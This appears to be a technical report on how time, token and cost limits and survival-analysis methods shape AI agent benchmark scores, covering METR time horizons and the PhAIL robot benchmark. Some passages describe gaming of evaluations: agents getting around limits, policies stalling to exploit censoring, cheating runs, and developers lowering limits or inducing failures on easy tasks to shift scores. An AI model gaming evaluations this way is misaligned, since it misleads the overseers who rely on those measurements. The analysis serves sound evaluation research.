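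| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

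The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Some evaluations of Terminal-Bench stop at about 1 million, and AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores did plateau, since a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

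Agents solved about 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks only when they had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need. Agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks of about a minute and millions for tasks of about an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks of roughly 2 hours 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to roughly 14 hours.

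A higher limit doesn't help every agent, though. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated business work and gave each task its own limit on tool calls. The limit was the number of calls in a known successful run, plus half the number of those calls that carried out business operations, to leave room for mistakes. On the longest tasks, 54% of the failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had over half of their calls left. More calls would probably not have helped those runs.

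The room for mistakes did matter for others. Among runs on the longest tasks that made an error early enough, 5.3% had succeeded by the time they used as many calls as the known successful run, and 27.4% by the full limit. On the shortest tasks, the share rose from 13.6% to 70.8%. A limit with no slack would mostly have measured whether agents avoid errors and missed their ability to correct them.

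### Why equal minutes are not equal budgets

A time limit tests the server's speed as well as the agent's ability. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists GPT 5.5 at 73.2% with a duration of 38 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 70.0% with a duration of just under 8 minutes. If those are typical run times, a 20-minute limit would cut off many more runs by GPT 5.5 than by Claude Opus 4.8 and could easily reverse their ranking. The difference in duration may come partly from how much text each model writes and partly from how fast its provider's servers are.

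*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) measured the effect of speed for a competition in which agents repair software using Google's Gemma 4 models. On the competition's hardware, the large model generates 38.1 tokens per second and the small one 105.8. One public agent limits each task to eight minutes, so the large model can generate at most about 17,000 tokens, and fewer if its tools take up some of that time. The small model could generate almost three times as many.

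In Nguyen's main tests of the large model, time limits stopped 68 of 510 runs, or 13%. They rarely stopped the small model, which usually finished within about two minutes. But on 24 tasks that both attempted, agents using the large model solved 16 and 19, while those using the small one solved 5. A low timeout rate can mean that an agent gives up or submits quickly.

In Wiedmann and colleagues' scientific tasks, agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and an even larger share of runs, 19.3%, timed out.

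A model's speed also depends on how busy its server is. Nguyen's large model generated 36.3 tokens per second when handling one long request at a time. With eight long requests at once, each received 9.2 tokens per second, so an eight-minute limit allowed about 4,400 tokens instead of 17,400. An evaluator who runs more tasks in parallel to save time can therefore turn successes into timeouts.

Nguyen tested on a faster machine by slowing it down. The software delayed each reply until 0.15 + 0.032*c* + 0.0007*n* seconds had passed, where *c* is the number of tokens generated and *n* the number of new tokens read. A reply of 1,000 tokens to 2,000 new ones would take about 34 seconds. Average run times came within 8% of those on the real hardware. Evaluators could use the same method to give every model a standard speed, but this would hide differences in speed that matter to users.

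Processors and memory affect scores too. On a slow machine, installing software takes longer, so more runs reach the time limit. If the machine has too little memory, the system may stop a program that would have worked. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that such settings alone can shift scores by more than the gap between leading models. According to ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources, and scores at the most and least generous levels differed by 6 percentage points, almost twice the gap between the two leading models on Vals AI's list.

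Giving agents up to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented failures unrelated to their ability, which makes the measurement more accurate. Resources beyond that helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed, which makes the test easier. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose a lower setting that left the scores unchanged.

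### What to limit

An evaluator can limit time, tokens, steps or money. Each choice holds a different cost equal and leaves a different way around the limit.

| Limit | What it holds equal | Whom it can penalize unfairly | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the user waits | Agents on slow or busy servers | Run many copies of the model at once |
| Tokens | How much text the model processes | Models that split the same text into more tokens | Leave the work to long-running programs, which use few tokens |
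| Steps | How many actions the agent takes | Agents that work in small steps | Put many commands into one script |
| Money | What the user pays | Models with high prices | Pass work to cheaper models |

The right unit depends on which part of a run uses the most resources. Wiedmann and colleagues limited time because running code took up most of each run, and a token limit would have left that part unrestricted. They didn't limit steps, since one step might read a small file and another might train a model. Tokens are the better unit for AISI's question about how performance grows with the work a model does, because token counts don't depend on server speed.

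A cost limit is the easiest for a customer to understand but is hard to reproduce. For one set of 720 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, Wiedmann and colleagues calculated a cost of $337 at list prices, but Anthropic billed them $124 because it discounted text it had already processed. A limit of 40 cents per run would cut off many of these runs at list prices but far fewer at the billed prices.

A single limit can also cover a whole benchmark. Nguyen's competition allows 12 hours in total for all tasks, which the agent attempts one after another, so time spent on a task it can't solve may prevent it from starting a later one. This rewards an agent for giving up at the right moment. It also makes the score on a task depend on the task's place in the order.

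### Deadlines, drafts and retries

An evaluator must decide whether to tell the agent about the limit. An agent that isn't told it has five minutes may reasonably start a program that takes an hour, as GPT-5.1 Codex seems to have done. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has disclosed the time limit to agents. This is fairer and closer to real work with a deadline, but it also lets an agent choose when to stop.

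Suppose an agent has a draft that is correct with 50% probability. If it continues, it has a 60% chance of finishing in time, and a finished version has a 70% chance of being correct. If a timeout scores zero, continuing succeeds with probability 60% × 70% = 42%, so the agent does better to submit the draft. If the evaluator grades whatever exists at the cut-off, and the draft is still intact, continuing succeeds with probability 42% + 40% × 50% = 62%, so the agent does better to continue.

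Grading saved work removes the reason to submit too early, but it can encourage an agent to keep working until the limit. An agent with a safe draft loses nothing by continuing, however small the chance of improvement. Evaluators can discourage this by reporting the time and tokens used beside the score. In their Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, a difference that would not be visible from the eight-hour limit alone.

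Retries are another form of budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that submitting more than once added 9.3 points when agents received no feedback, and 25.2 points when they received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. The second figure is more informative about tasks where a user can check the result, such as breaking into a test system, than about exam questions, where the feedback lets an agent keep guessing until it is right. With 999 submissions, an agent could find any whole-number answer from 1 to 999 without understanding the question.

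Submitters can also raise a score by retrying tasks. Harbor requires at least five attempts per task and lets submitters rerun failed tasks and attach the results. If this includes tasks that the agent got wrong, a submitter can benefit from luck. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. The submitter makes five attempts, and adds five more only if fewer than three succeed. Even if every attempt counts, the expected score is 54.7% rather than 50%, because the submitter dilutes bad results with more attempts but leaves good results alone. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents this.

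### Tight and generous limits

A tight limit makes sense when the score is meant to predict how useful an agent is to someone with a deadline. Generous limits are also expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations are getting longer while faster model releases leave less time to run them.

One way to find an economical limit is to compare the cost per success, with failed attempts included, at several limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes this method, which the security company Irregular proposed. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at $0.20 per million tokens, and every unsolved run continues to the limit:

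| Token limit | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 20 | $92 | $4.60 |
| 10 million | 40 | $162 | $4.05 |
| 50 million | 45 | $622 | $13.82 |

The 10-million-token limit has the lowest cost per success. Raising it to 50 million adds five successes at $92 each, because most of the money goes to runs that never succeed. In experiments on difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased.

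But the cheapest limit is a poor choice for estimating risk. An attacker might pay $92 for a successful break-in, so an evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens would miss successes that the attacker could afford. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a decision about whether the model is dangerous. A higher limit need not be expensive, since runs at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and all cost less than $60.

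For risk estimates, the evaluator should therefore keep raising the limit until the score levels off, or report the score as a lower bound if the money runs out first. A developer who wants a model to look safe has an incentive to set a low limit, because that lowers the score without any change to the model.

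## Measuring time to completion when some runs never complete

Suppose an agent makes ten runs, each with a 60-minute limit. Four succeed, after 10, 20, 20 and 40 minutes. An unrelated outage ends one run at minute 30, and the limit ends the other five. The successful runs took 22.5 minutes on average, but this leaves out every run that needed more than an hour.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such data. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces its two main quantities for cancer research, where the event is often death or relapse. The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that the event has not happened by time *t*. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among subjects who have not yet had it. For an agent, the event is success, so *S*(*t*) is the probability that the task is still unsolved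 at time *t*, and a low curve is good. The hazard shows whether more time helps. In the example, three of ten runs succeed in the first 20 minutes, one of the remaining seven in the next 20, and none of the last five after that.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator calculates the curve from censored data. At each time when a run succeeds, it multiplies the current value of *S* by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of runs that succeed at that time and *n* is the number still going just before it.

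| Minute | Runs still going | What happens | *S* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 success | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 20 | 9 | 2 successes | 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 |
| 30 | 7 | Outage | 0.7 |
| 40 | 6 | 1 success | 0.7 × 5/6 = 0.583 |
| 60 | 5 | Limit reached | 0.583 |

The estimated chance of success within the hour is therefore 41.7%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 40%, and dropping it would give 44.4%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is in between because it accounts for the run's 30 minutes without success. Of the six other runs that got that far, one succeeded, so the interrupted run counts as one sixth of a success.

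The curve never falls to 0.5, so the median completion time is more than 60 minutes, but we can't say how much more. The ordinary mean is also unknown. The restricted mean time avoids this problem by counting every run that would take longer than a fixed limit as taking exactly that limit. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as the area under the survival curve up to the limit. With a limit of 60 minutes, it is 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.583, or 44.7 minutes, about twice the average among finishers.

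The Kaplan-Meier estimator can be accurate when its assumptions hold. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 cases with a true median of 25 and censored about 31% of them at random times. The Kaplan-Meier median was 25.1, while dropping the censored cases gave 22.1.

The event being timed can also be a failure, in which case a longer time is better. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) offered language models a small reward at each of 20 steps, or a larger one for waiting until the end. Across 84,540 runs, the restricted mean time before a model took the small reward was 16.5 steps.

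### Penalties and restarts

Researchers who compare algorithms have other ways to include unfinished runs. The penalized average runtime, or PAR-*k*, counts each unsolved problem as *k* times the limit. In the example, PAR-2 is (90 + 5 × 120)/9, or 76.7 minutes, excluding the outage. The expected running time is the total time spent on all runs divided by the number of successes. In the example, it is 420/4, or 105 minutes, including the outage's 30 minutes.

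Contests for programs that solve logic problems often use PAR-2. In the best known, the SAT Competition, programs determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets a limit of 5,000 seconds for 2026, so an unsolved problem counts as 10,000 seconds. The PB26 competition, which covers a related type of problem, adopted PAR-2 for its main ranking this year. It previously ranked programs by the number of problems solved and used time only to break ties, so solving one more problem outweighed any difference in speed. In SMT-COMP, a program built on someone else's can win a division only if it improves the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%.

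Expected running time estimates how long an algorithm would take to succeed if it restarted after every failed run, as *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) explains. The metric comes from research on numerical optimization, where time is usually measured in function evaluations. *COCO* (2016), which describes a platform for comparing optimization algorithms, treats each restart as an independent attempt.

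That assumption suits an algorithm that starts from a random point, but it can be badly wrong for an agent facing different tasks. Suppose an agent always solves one task in 10 minutes and never solves another within the 60-minute limit. Its expected running time is 70 minutes per success, although no number of restarts would solve the second task. The figure is still useful as a measure of the total time spent per solved task.

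The measures can disagree about which agent is better. Suppose agent A solves every task in 50 minutes, while agent B solves 30% of its tasks in 10 minutes and runs out of time on the rest:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean among finishers | 50 min | 10 min | B |
| Restricted mean time | 50 min | 45 min | B |
| PAR-2 | 50 min | 87 min | A |
| Expected running time | 50 min | 150 min | A |

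The mean among finishers rewards an agent for abandoning slow tasks. The restricted mean rewards quick successes but gives nearly the same score to a run that succeeds at minute 59 and one that never succeeds. PAR-2 adds a penalty for each failure, which an agent can't reduce by quitting early. Expected running time also penalizes failures, but an agent can shrink that penalty by quitting early. If the agent in the first example gave up after 20 minutes, it would lose the success at minute 40, yet its expected running time would drop from 105 minutes to about 63 (190/3).

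### What a solution is worth

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) argues that a score for running times should be based on how much a solution is worth to the user at each moment. It compares two algorithms on 100 problems. The first solves 99 in one second each and works on the last for ten days without success. The second spends ten days on each problem and solves none. Almost anyone would prefer the first, but average running time can't justify this choice, because the first algorithm might need 100 years for its last problem, while the second might have been about to solve all of its problems.

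Graham and colleagues prove that a user ranks algorithms by expected utility if the user's preferences meet six conditions. Four adapt the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The other two are that an earlier solution is at least as good as a later one, and that solving the problem before time runs out is better than not solving it. The utility is 1 for an immediate solution and falls to 0 at the time limit. One can find the utility of a solution after 20 minutes by asking the user to compare that solution with a gamble between an immediate solution and no solution. If the user is indifferent when the chance of an immediate solution is 70%, the utility is 0.7.

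This approach reveals the assumptions behind the usual scores. For a user who pays for computing time and receives a fixed value for each solution, minimizing the capped average time, which is the restricted mean without censoring, is right only if that value is zero. Graham and colleagues call that assumption "ridiculous", since nobody would then run the algorithm.

By the same reasoning, the penalty in PAR-*k* amounts to valuing a solution at *k* − 1 times the time limit. With a 60-minute limit, a solution is worth 60 minutes of computing under PAR-2 and 540 under PAR-10. The choice of *k* can change a ranking. If agent C solves 80% of its tasks in 10 minutes each and runs out of time on the rest, its PAR-2 score is 32 minutes, better than agent A's 50. Its PAR-10 score is 128 minutes, much worse than A's. The organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition listed scores for penalty factors from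 10 to 10,000, and at the upper end speed hardly matters.

Raising the limit can also improve PAR-2, because fewer runs incur the penalty. In the ten-run example, raising the limit from 39 to 40 minutes lets one more run succeed and lowers PAR-2 from 57.6 to 54.4 minutes.

However, the objection to the capped average doesn't apply to every user. If a user values solutions, doesn't pay for computing time, and is equally likely to need the answer at any moment in the next hour, Graham and colleagues' formulas give a solution at minute *t* a utility of 1 − *t*/60. Maximizing the average utility is then the same as minimizing the capped average. The capped average is therefore a sensible score for someone with an uncertain deadline, but not for someone who only needs the answer by the end of the hour.

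These differences affect real comparisons. Graham and colleagues re-ranked the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition under several utility functions, and each gave a different top three. They also searched 972 configurations of the solver minisat for the best one under each of four functions. In the worst case, a configuration chosen for the wrong function achieved only 63% of the utility available.

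Utility is also easier to measure than average time. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) explains that even very rare, extremely long runs can dominate an average, so ruling them out takes a huge number of experiments. Such runs can barely change expected utility, because a very late solution is worth almost nothing. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports that a method based on this idea is now competitive with widely used methods that offer no guarantees.

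The main difficulty for a public benchmark is that its users have different deadlines and costs. Publishing the whole survival curve lets each user apply their own utility function, which no single average allows.

### When operators stop hopeless runs

Kaplan-Meier estimation assumes non-informative censoring. By this, Clark and colleagues mean that people who drop out of a study at a given time should be as likely to have the event later as those who remain. An unrelated outage meets this condition, and so does a single time limit for all runs. The limit ends the curve, but it stops every remaining run at the same moment regardless of its prospects. If some tasks have shorter limits than others, pooling them into one curve assumes that the tasks cut off early are like those still running. An analyst should then calculate a separate curve for each group of similar tasks.

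The assumption that censored runs would have succeeded as often as the runs that continued fails badly when operators stop runs that look hopeless. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 would succeed at minute 40 and 50 would never succeed. At minute 30, operators stop 40 of the 50 that would never succeed, and an analyst records them as censored. That leaves 60 runs at minute 40, of which 50 succeed, so the estimated success rate is 83% instead of 50%. An agent that fails conspicuously, for example by repeating the same command, would score better than one whose failures are harder to spot.

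Counting the stopped runs as failures would prevent this, but it would penalize agents that might have recovered. If full runs are too expensive, the evaluator can choose a quarter of the hopeless-looking runs at random, let them continue, and give each a weight of four. In the example, ten of the 40 runs would continue and none would succeed. With the weighting, they would count as 40 failures, which brings the estimate back to 50%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and it works because the runs that continue are chosen at random rather than by how they are going.

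### Runs that can no longer succeed

Some runs end in a way that rules out success, such as when the agent deletes the only copy of the data, submits a wrong answer or gives up. These endings are competing events, and treating them as censored is a mistake, because censoring implies that success may still come later.

Medical researchers make the same mistake when they treat deaths as censored in studies of relapse. Alligon and colleagues cite stem-cell transplant data for which this method put the five-year probability of relapse at 51.5%, when the correct figure was 31.6%.

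In the ten-run example, suppose that two of the five runs that reached the limit had in fact wrecked their task at minute 15. The estimated chance of success within the hour now depends on how the analyst treats them:

| Treatment of the two wrecked runs | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Censored at minute 15 | 51.8% |
| Kept in the data with an infinite completion time | 41.7% |
| Cumulative incidence | 42.5% |

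The first estimate is impossible because the success rate can't be above 50%. Four runs succeeded, and the only other run that could have succeeded within the hour is the one the outage ended.

Cumulative incidence is the standard method for competing events. At each success time, it multiplies the estimated share of runs that have neither succeeded nor failed by the success rate among them. This adds 0.1 at minute 10, 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2 at minute 20, and 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 at minute 40. The total is slightly higher than with infinite times because of the outage. The interrupted run could still have succeeded, so cumulative incidence estimates its chance of success from the four other runs that still could. The infinite-time method uses six runs, including the two wrecked ones.

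### Robot arms with a stopwatch

PhAIL, a robot benchmark that Arkhangelskiy published in May 2026, applies these ideas. Four AI models controlled a robot arm that handled wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. Each model was trained on the same 449 demonstrations with its developers' default settings. People also operated the arm by remote control in 396 runs, which serve as the human reference. Software chose at random which model ran next, and the operator didn't know which one it was.

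Each run involves several items, with a limit of 30 seconds per item. The time for each successful placement runs from the previous one. If the run ends with items left over, the unfinished attempt counts as one censored time. An item gets an infinite time if it is out of reach, causes a safety stop, or has been dropped and not picked up by the end of the run. The restricted mean counts an infinite time as 240 seconds, the cap.

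| Controller | Restricted mean time | Speed relative to human | Placed within 30 seconds | Chance of beating a human placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10.5 s | 100% | – | – |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 47% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 51% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 44% | 13.4% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | – | 2.7% |

Even the best models were about seven times slower than people. The relative speed in the table is an average of separate ratios for the four objects, so OpenPI leads on that measure while GR00T leads on the overall restricted mean. The difference between the two models is too small to matter.

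ACT comes third on the restricted mean and on relative speed, but first on the chance that one of its placements is faster than a human one. Its success curve crosses those of OpenPI and GR00T because ACT makes more very fast placements but falls behind later. Since people are so quick, the comparison with them depends almost entirely on the first few seconds. Arkhangelskiy recommends relative speed as the main score, which makes sense for a warehouse that has to move every item.

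To test whether two models differ, Arkhangelskiy measures the largest vertical gap between their success curves for each object and averages the four gaps. This test could reliably distinguish ACT from GR00T with 25 runs per object and ACT from OpenPI with 30. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds, or comparing restricted means, could not do so with up to 30 runs. But the test doesn't show which model is better, and when the curves cross, that depends on the user's deadline.

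### Could stalling pay?

Depending on the model, 64% to 89% of runs ended in a timeout, so censoring them matters a great deal. If a robot freezes in front of a difficult item until the run times out, its time is censored, but if it tries to lift the item and knocks it off the table, its time is counted as infinite.

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts. It places 50 items in 20 seconds each and 10 in 150 seconds each, and knocks the other 40 out of reach. Its success rate is 60% and its restricted mean is 121 seconds. A second policy places the same 60 items in the same times but freezes on the other 40, each time with 100 seconds of the run left. At 150 seconds, only ten attempts remain in the calculation, and all ten succeed. The estimated success rate rises to 100% and the restricted mean falls to 85 seconds, although the second policy places no more items than the first.

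Freezing helps only if the limit cuts off the frozen attempts before some other attempts succeed. If every frozen attempt lasted the full 240 seconds, the two policies would have the same score. But freezing has another advantage, because items the robot never reaches don't enter the data. A policy that freezes with five items left records one censored attempt, while one that knocks all five away records five failures.

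Nothing in PhAIL's results suggests that a model did this deliberately. The models learned from demonstrations, not from the benchmark's score. The danger would arise if developers used the score to choose between versions of a model. A good check would be to recalculate the ranking, counting every timed-out attempt as a failure, and publish the number of items placed per run.

The time limit also causes a subtler bias. If a robot needs 100 seconds per item in a 240-second run, its third attempt gets only 40 seconds. *Dependence modeling for recurrent event times subject to right-censoring with D-vine copulas* (2017) calls this "induced dependent right-censoring", because the time left for later events depends on how long the earlier ones took. In PhAIL, placement times within a run are strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.71), so the limit tends to cut slow attempts off soonest. This violates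 the assumption of non-informative censoring and probably makes the models look faster than they are. Arkhangelskiy calculates margins of error by resampling whole runs, which accounts for the correlation but doesn't remove the bias.

One remedy is to drop the final censored interval for anyone with at least one completed interval, and to weight people so that those with many events don't dominate. *A New Class of Mark-Specific Proportional Hazards Models for Recurrent Events* (2025) applies this to patients' opioid refills. For robots, this would reward a policy that places one easy item and then freezes, because the frozen attempt would disappear from the data. Measuring the time to the first placement and the time to empty the bin would be safer, since only the run's fixed limit censors these.

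### Predicting completion times under a budget

Before a run starts, a user may want to know how long it is likely to take. In November 2026, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* introduced PROBE, a method that predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed. With a target of 90%, at least nine in ten tasks should succeed within their predicted bounds.

Checking a bound costs money. A run that stops after 30 steps doesn't show whether a bound of 80 steps was right. PROBE therefore checks each bound with some probability. In its simplest form, it either runs the task until the agent succeeds or reaches the bound, or doesn't run it at all. Because PROBE sets these probabilities, the censoring is non-informative by design.

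Suppose PROBE has a 25% chance of running a task, and its model predicts a 20% chance that the agent will miss the bound. If PROBE doesn't run the task, it records the predicted error of 0.2. If it runs the task and the agent misses the bound, it records 1/0.25 = 4, minus a correction of 0.6, or 3.4. If the agent succeeds in time, it records −0.6. The average of these values equals the true probability of a miss, even if the model's prediction is wrong. For example, if the true probability is 50%, the average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.5 × 3.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5. PROBE then raises its future bounds when the recorded error is above the 10% target and lowers them when it is below. It sets the probability of running each task to bring the success rate as close to the target as the budget allows.

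The method guarantees that the expected number of extra steps per task stays within the budget on average. It also guarantees a lower limit on the average probability that tasks succeed within their bounds. This limit is the target adjusted by several error terms, and it can be loose. With 1,000 tasks, at least a 10% chance of running each one, and 95% confidence, the term that allows for chance would by itself reduce a 90% target to about 65%. The other terms can raise or lower the limit.

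PROBE did much better than this in tests on software engineering, medical document search, and instruction following. The last two tests used 1,000 tasks and an average budget of 25 steps per task. In the software and medical tests, the raw predictions were too low, and a simpler correction made the bounds unnecessarily high. PROBE came close to the 90% target with tighter bounds. The software test measures the number of steps in a recorded run, so it is less relevant to completion times than it appears. If the records include failed runs, a bound on that number predicts when the agent will stop, whether or not it has fixed the bug.

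Tasks that an agent can never solve are a harder problem, because their completion time is infinite and no finite bound can be right for them. If an agent can solve only 60% of its tasks, finite bounds can hold for at most 60% of them, so they can't reach a 90% target however large they are. The guarantee covers the average over all tasks, so a user given a bound of 80 steps for one task still doesn't know whether the agent can solve it.

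## Reading time-horizon curves as survival curves

The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in March 2025, is the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the agent has an estimated 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

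METR runs each agent several times on each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records every run as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of 60 minutes, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

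A time-horizon curve looks like a survival curve, and several researchers have read it as one. The event here is failure, so a high curve is good. But the horizontal axis shows how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't measure how long an agent can work, and evaluators can't use it to decide where to set a time limit.

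### Timing tasks that some people fail

METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very long times than an ordinary average. For HCAST, the main set of longer tasks in the original study, METR used 286 of about 460 attempts, excluding failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

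Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for this. Measuring how each task's success rate grows with time would have taken far more attempts than they could collect. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI agent, such as boredom or lack of expertise. The pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the agents' horizons. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in four, and a third is still working when the attempt ends at eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. The Kaplan-Meier median, which counts the third person as needing more than eight hours, is 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

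*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the related criticism that METR times tasks using only the people who succeeded but judges agents at fixed success rates. If 30% of people finish an eight-hour task and an agent finishes it 40% of the time, the agent is more reliable than the people but still falls below the 50% threshold. In a January note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) defends leaving out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but agrees that survival analysis would make the measured task lengths longer.

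Survival analysis wouldn't fully solve the problem either. People probably give up early when the task is going badly, so treating them as censored would still make the task look shorter than it is.

When Kwa and colleagues scored people the same way as the agents, the human time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, but it still shows that the human horizon depends heavily on whether human failures are counted.

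A different error probably makes the longest tasks look too long. If no one has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. In a March note, METR (2026) calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates tend to be ones METR overestimated, which raises the best agents' horizons. A rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The two errors work in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the best agents' horizons are too high or too low.

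### Scoring agents that don't finish

METR limits the tokens and time for each run, but in describing its method it doesn't explicitly say how it scores a run that reaches a limit. Because fitting the curve requires scoring every run as a success or a failure, such a run presumably counts as a failure unless the agent's work already meets the task's passing score. METR also checks afterwards whether the agent had enough tokens.

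METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks. A few runs in the original study still failed for this reason, so the usual figure of eight runs per task is approximate. GPT-2 couldn't use the agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all the longer tasks. This was a safe guess, since the much more capable GPT-3 scored zero on them.

The team read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and classified 16 as "premature task abandonment", in which the agent gave up partway or submitted work without checking it. A higher limit would probably not have helped those runs.

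The scoring of disputed runs can matter much more. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the larger figure mostly indicates a horizon too long for those tasks to measure.

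The logistic curve also has a flaw that could reward an agent for failing easy tasks. METR's March note describes a test in which its analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few real failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. A developer could therefore raise a strong model's 50% horizon by making it fail some easy tasks, although its 80% horizon would fall.

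If the slope is fixed in advance, an extra success can only raise the horizon. METR compared several curves, and the version with one slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that some ranges of task length contain only a few tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR has since increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but a few tasks can still have a large effect. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects the small number of tasks involved.

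### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any one of them ruins the whole attempt.

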